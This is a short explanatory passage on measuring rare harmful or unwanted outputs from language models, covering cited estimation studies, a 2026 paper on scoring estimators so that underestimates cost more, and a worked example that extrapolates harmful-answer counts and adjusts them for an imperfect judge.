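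Eshra and colleagues applied this to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but measured excessively long answers rather than harmful ones. Their prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

An estimate of zero may just mean that the method missed the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring estimation methods in a way that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The paper deals with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

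Suppose a developer tests Best-of-16 on five million representative queries and finds two harmful answers among those returned. The best estimate for ten million such queries is then four harmful answers, with a 95% range from about 0.5 to 14. That range accounts only for sampling error. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the estimate and both ends of the range should be about twice as high.
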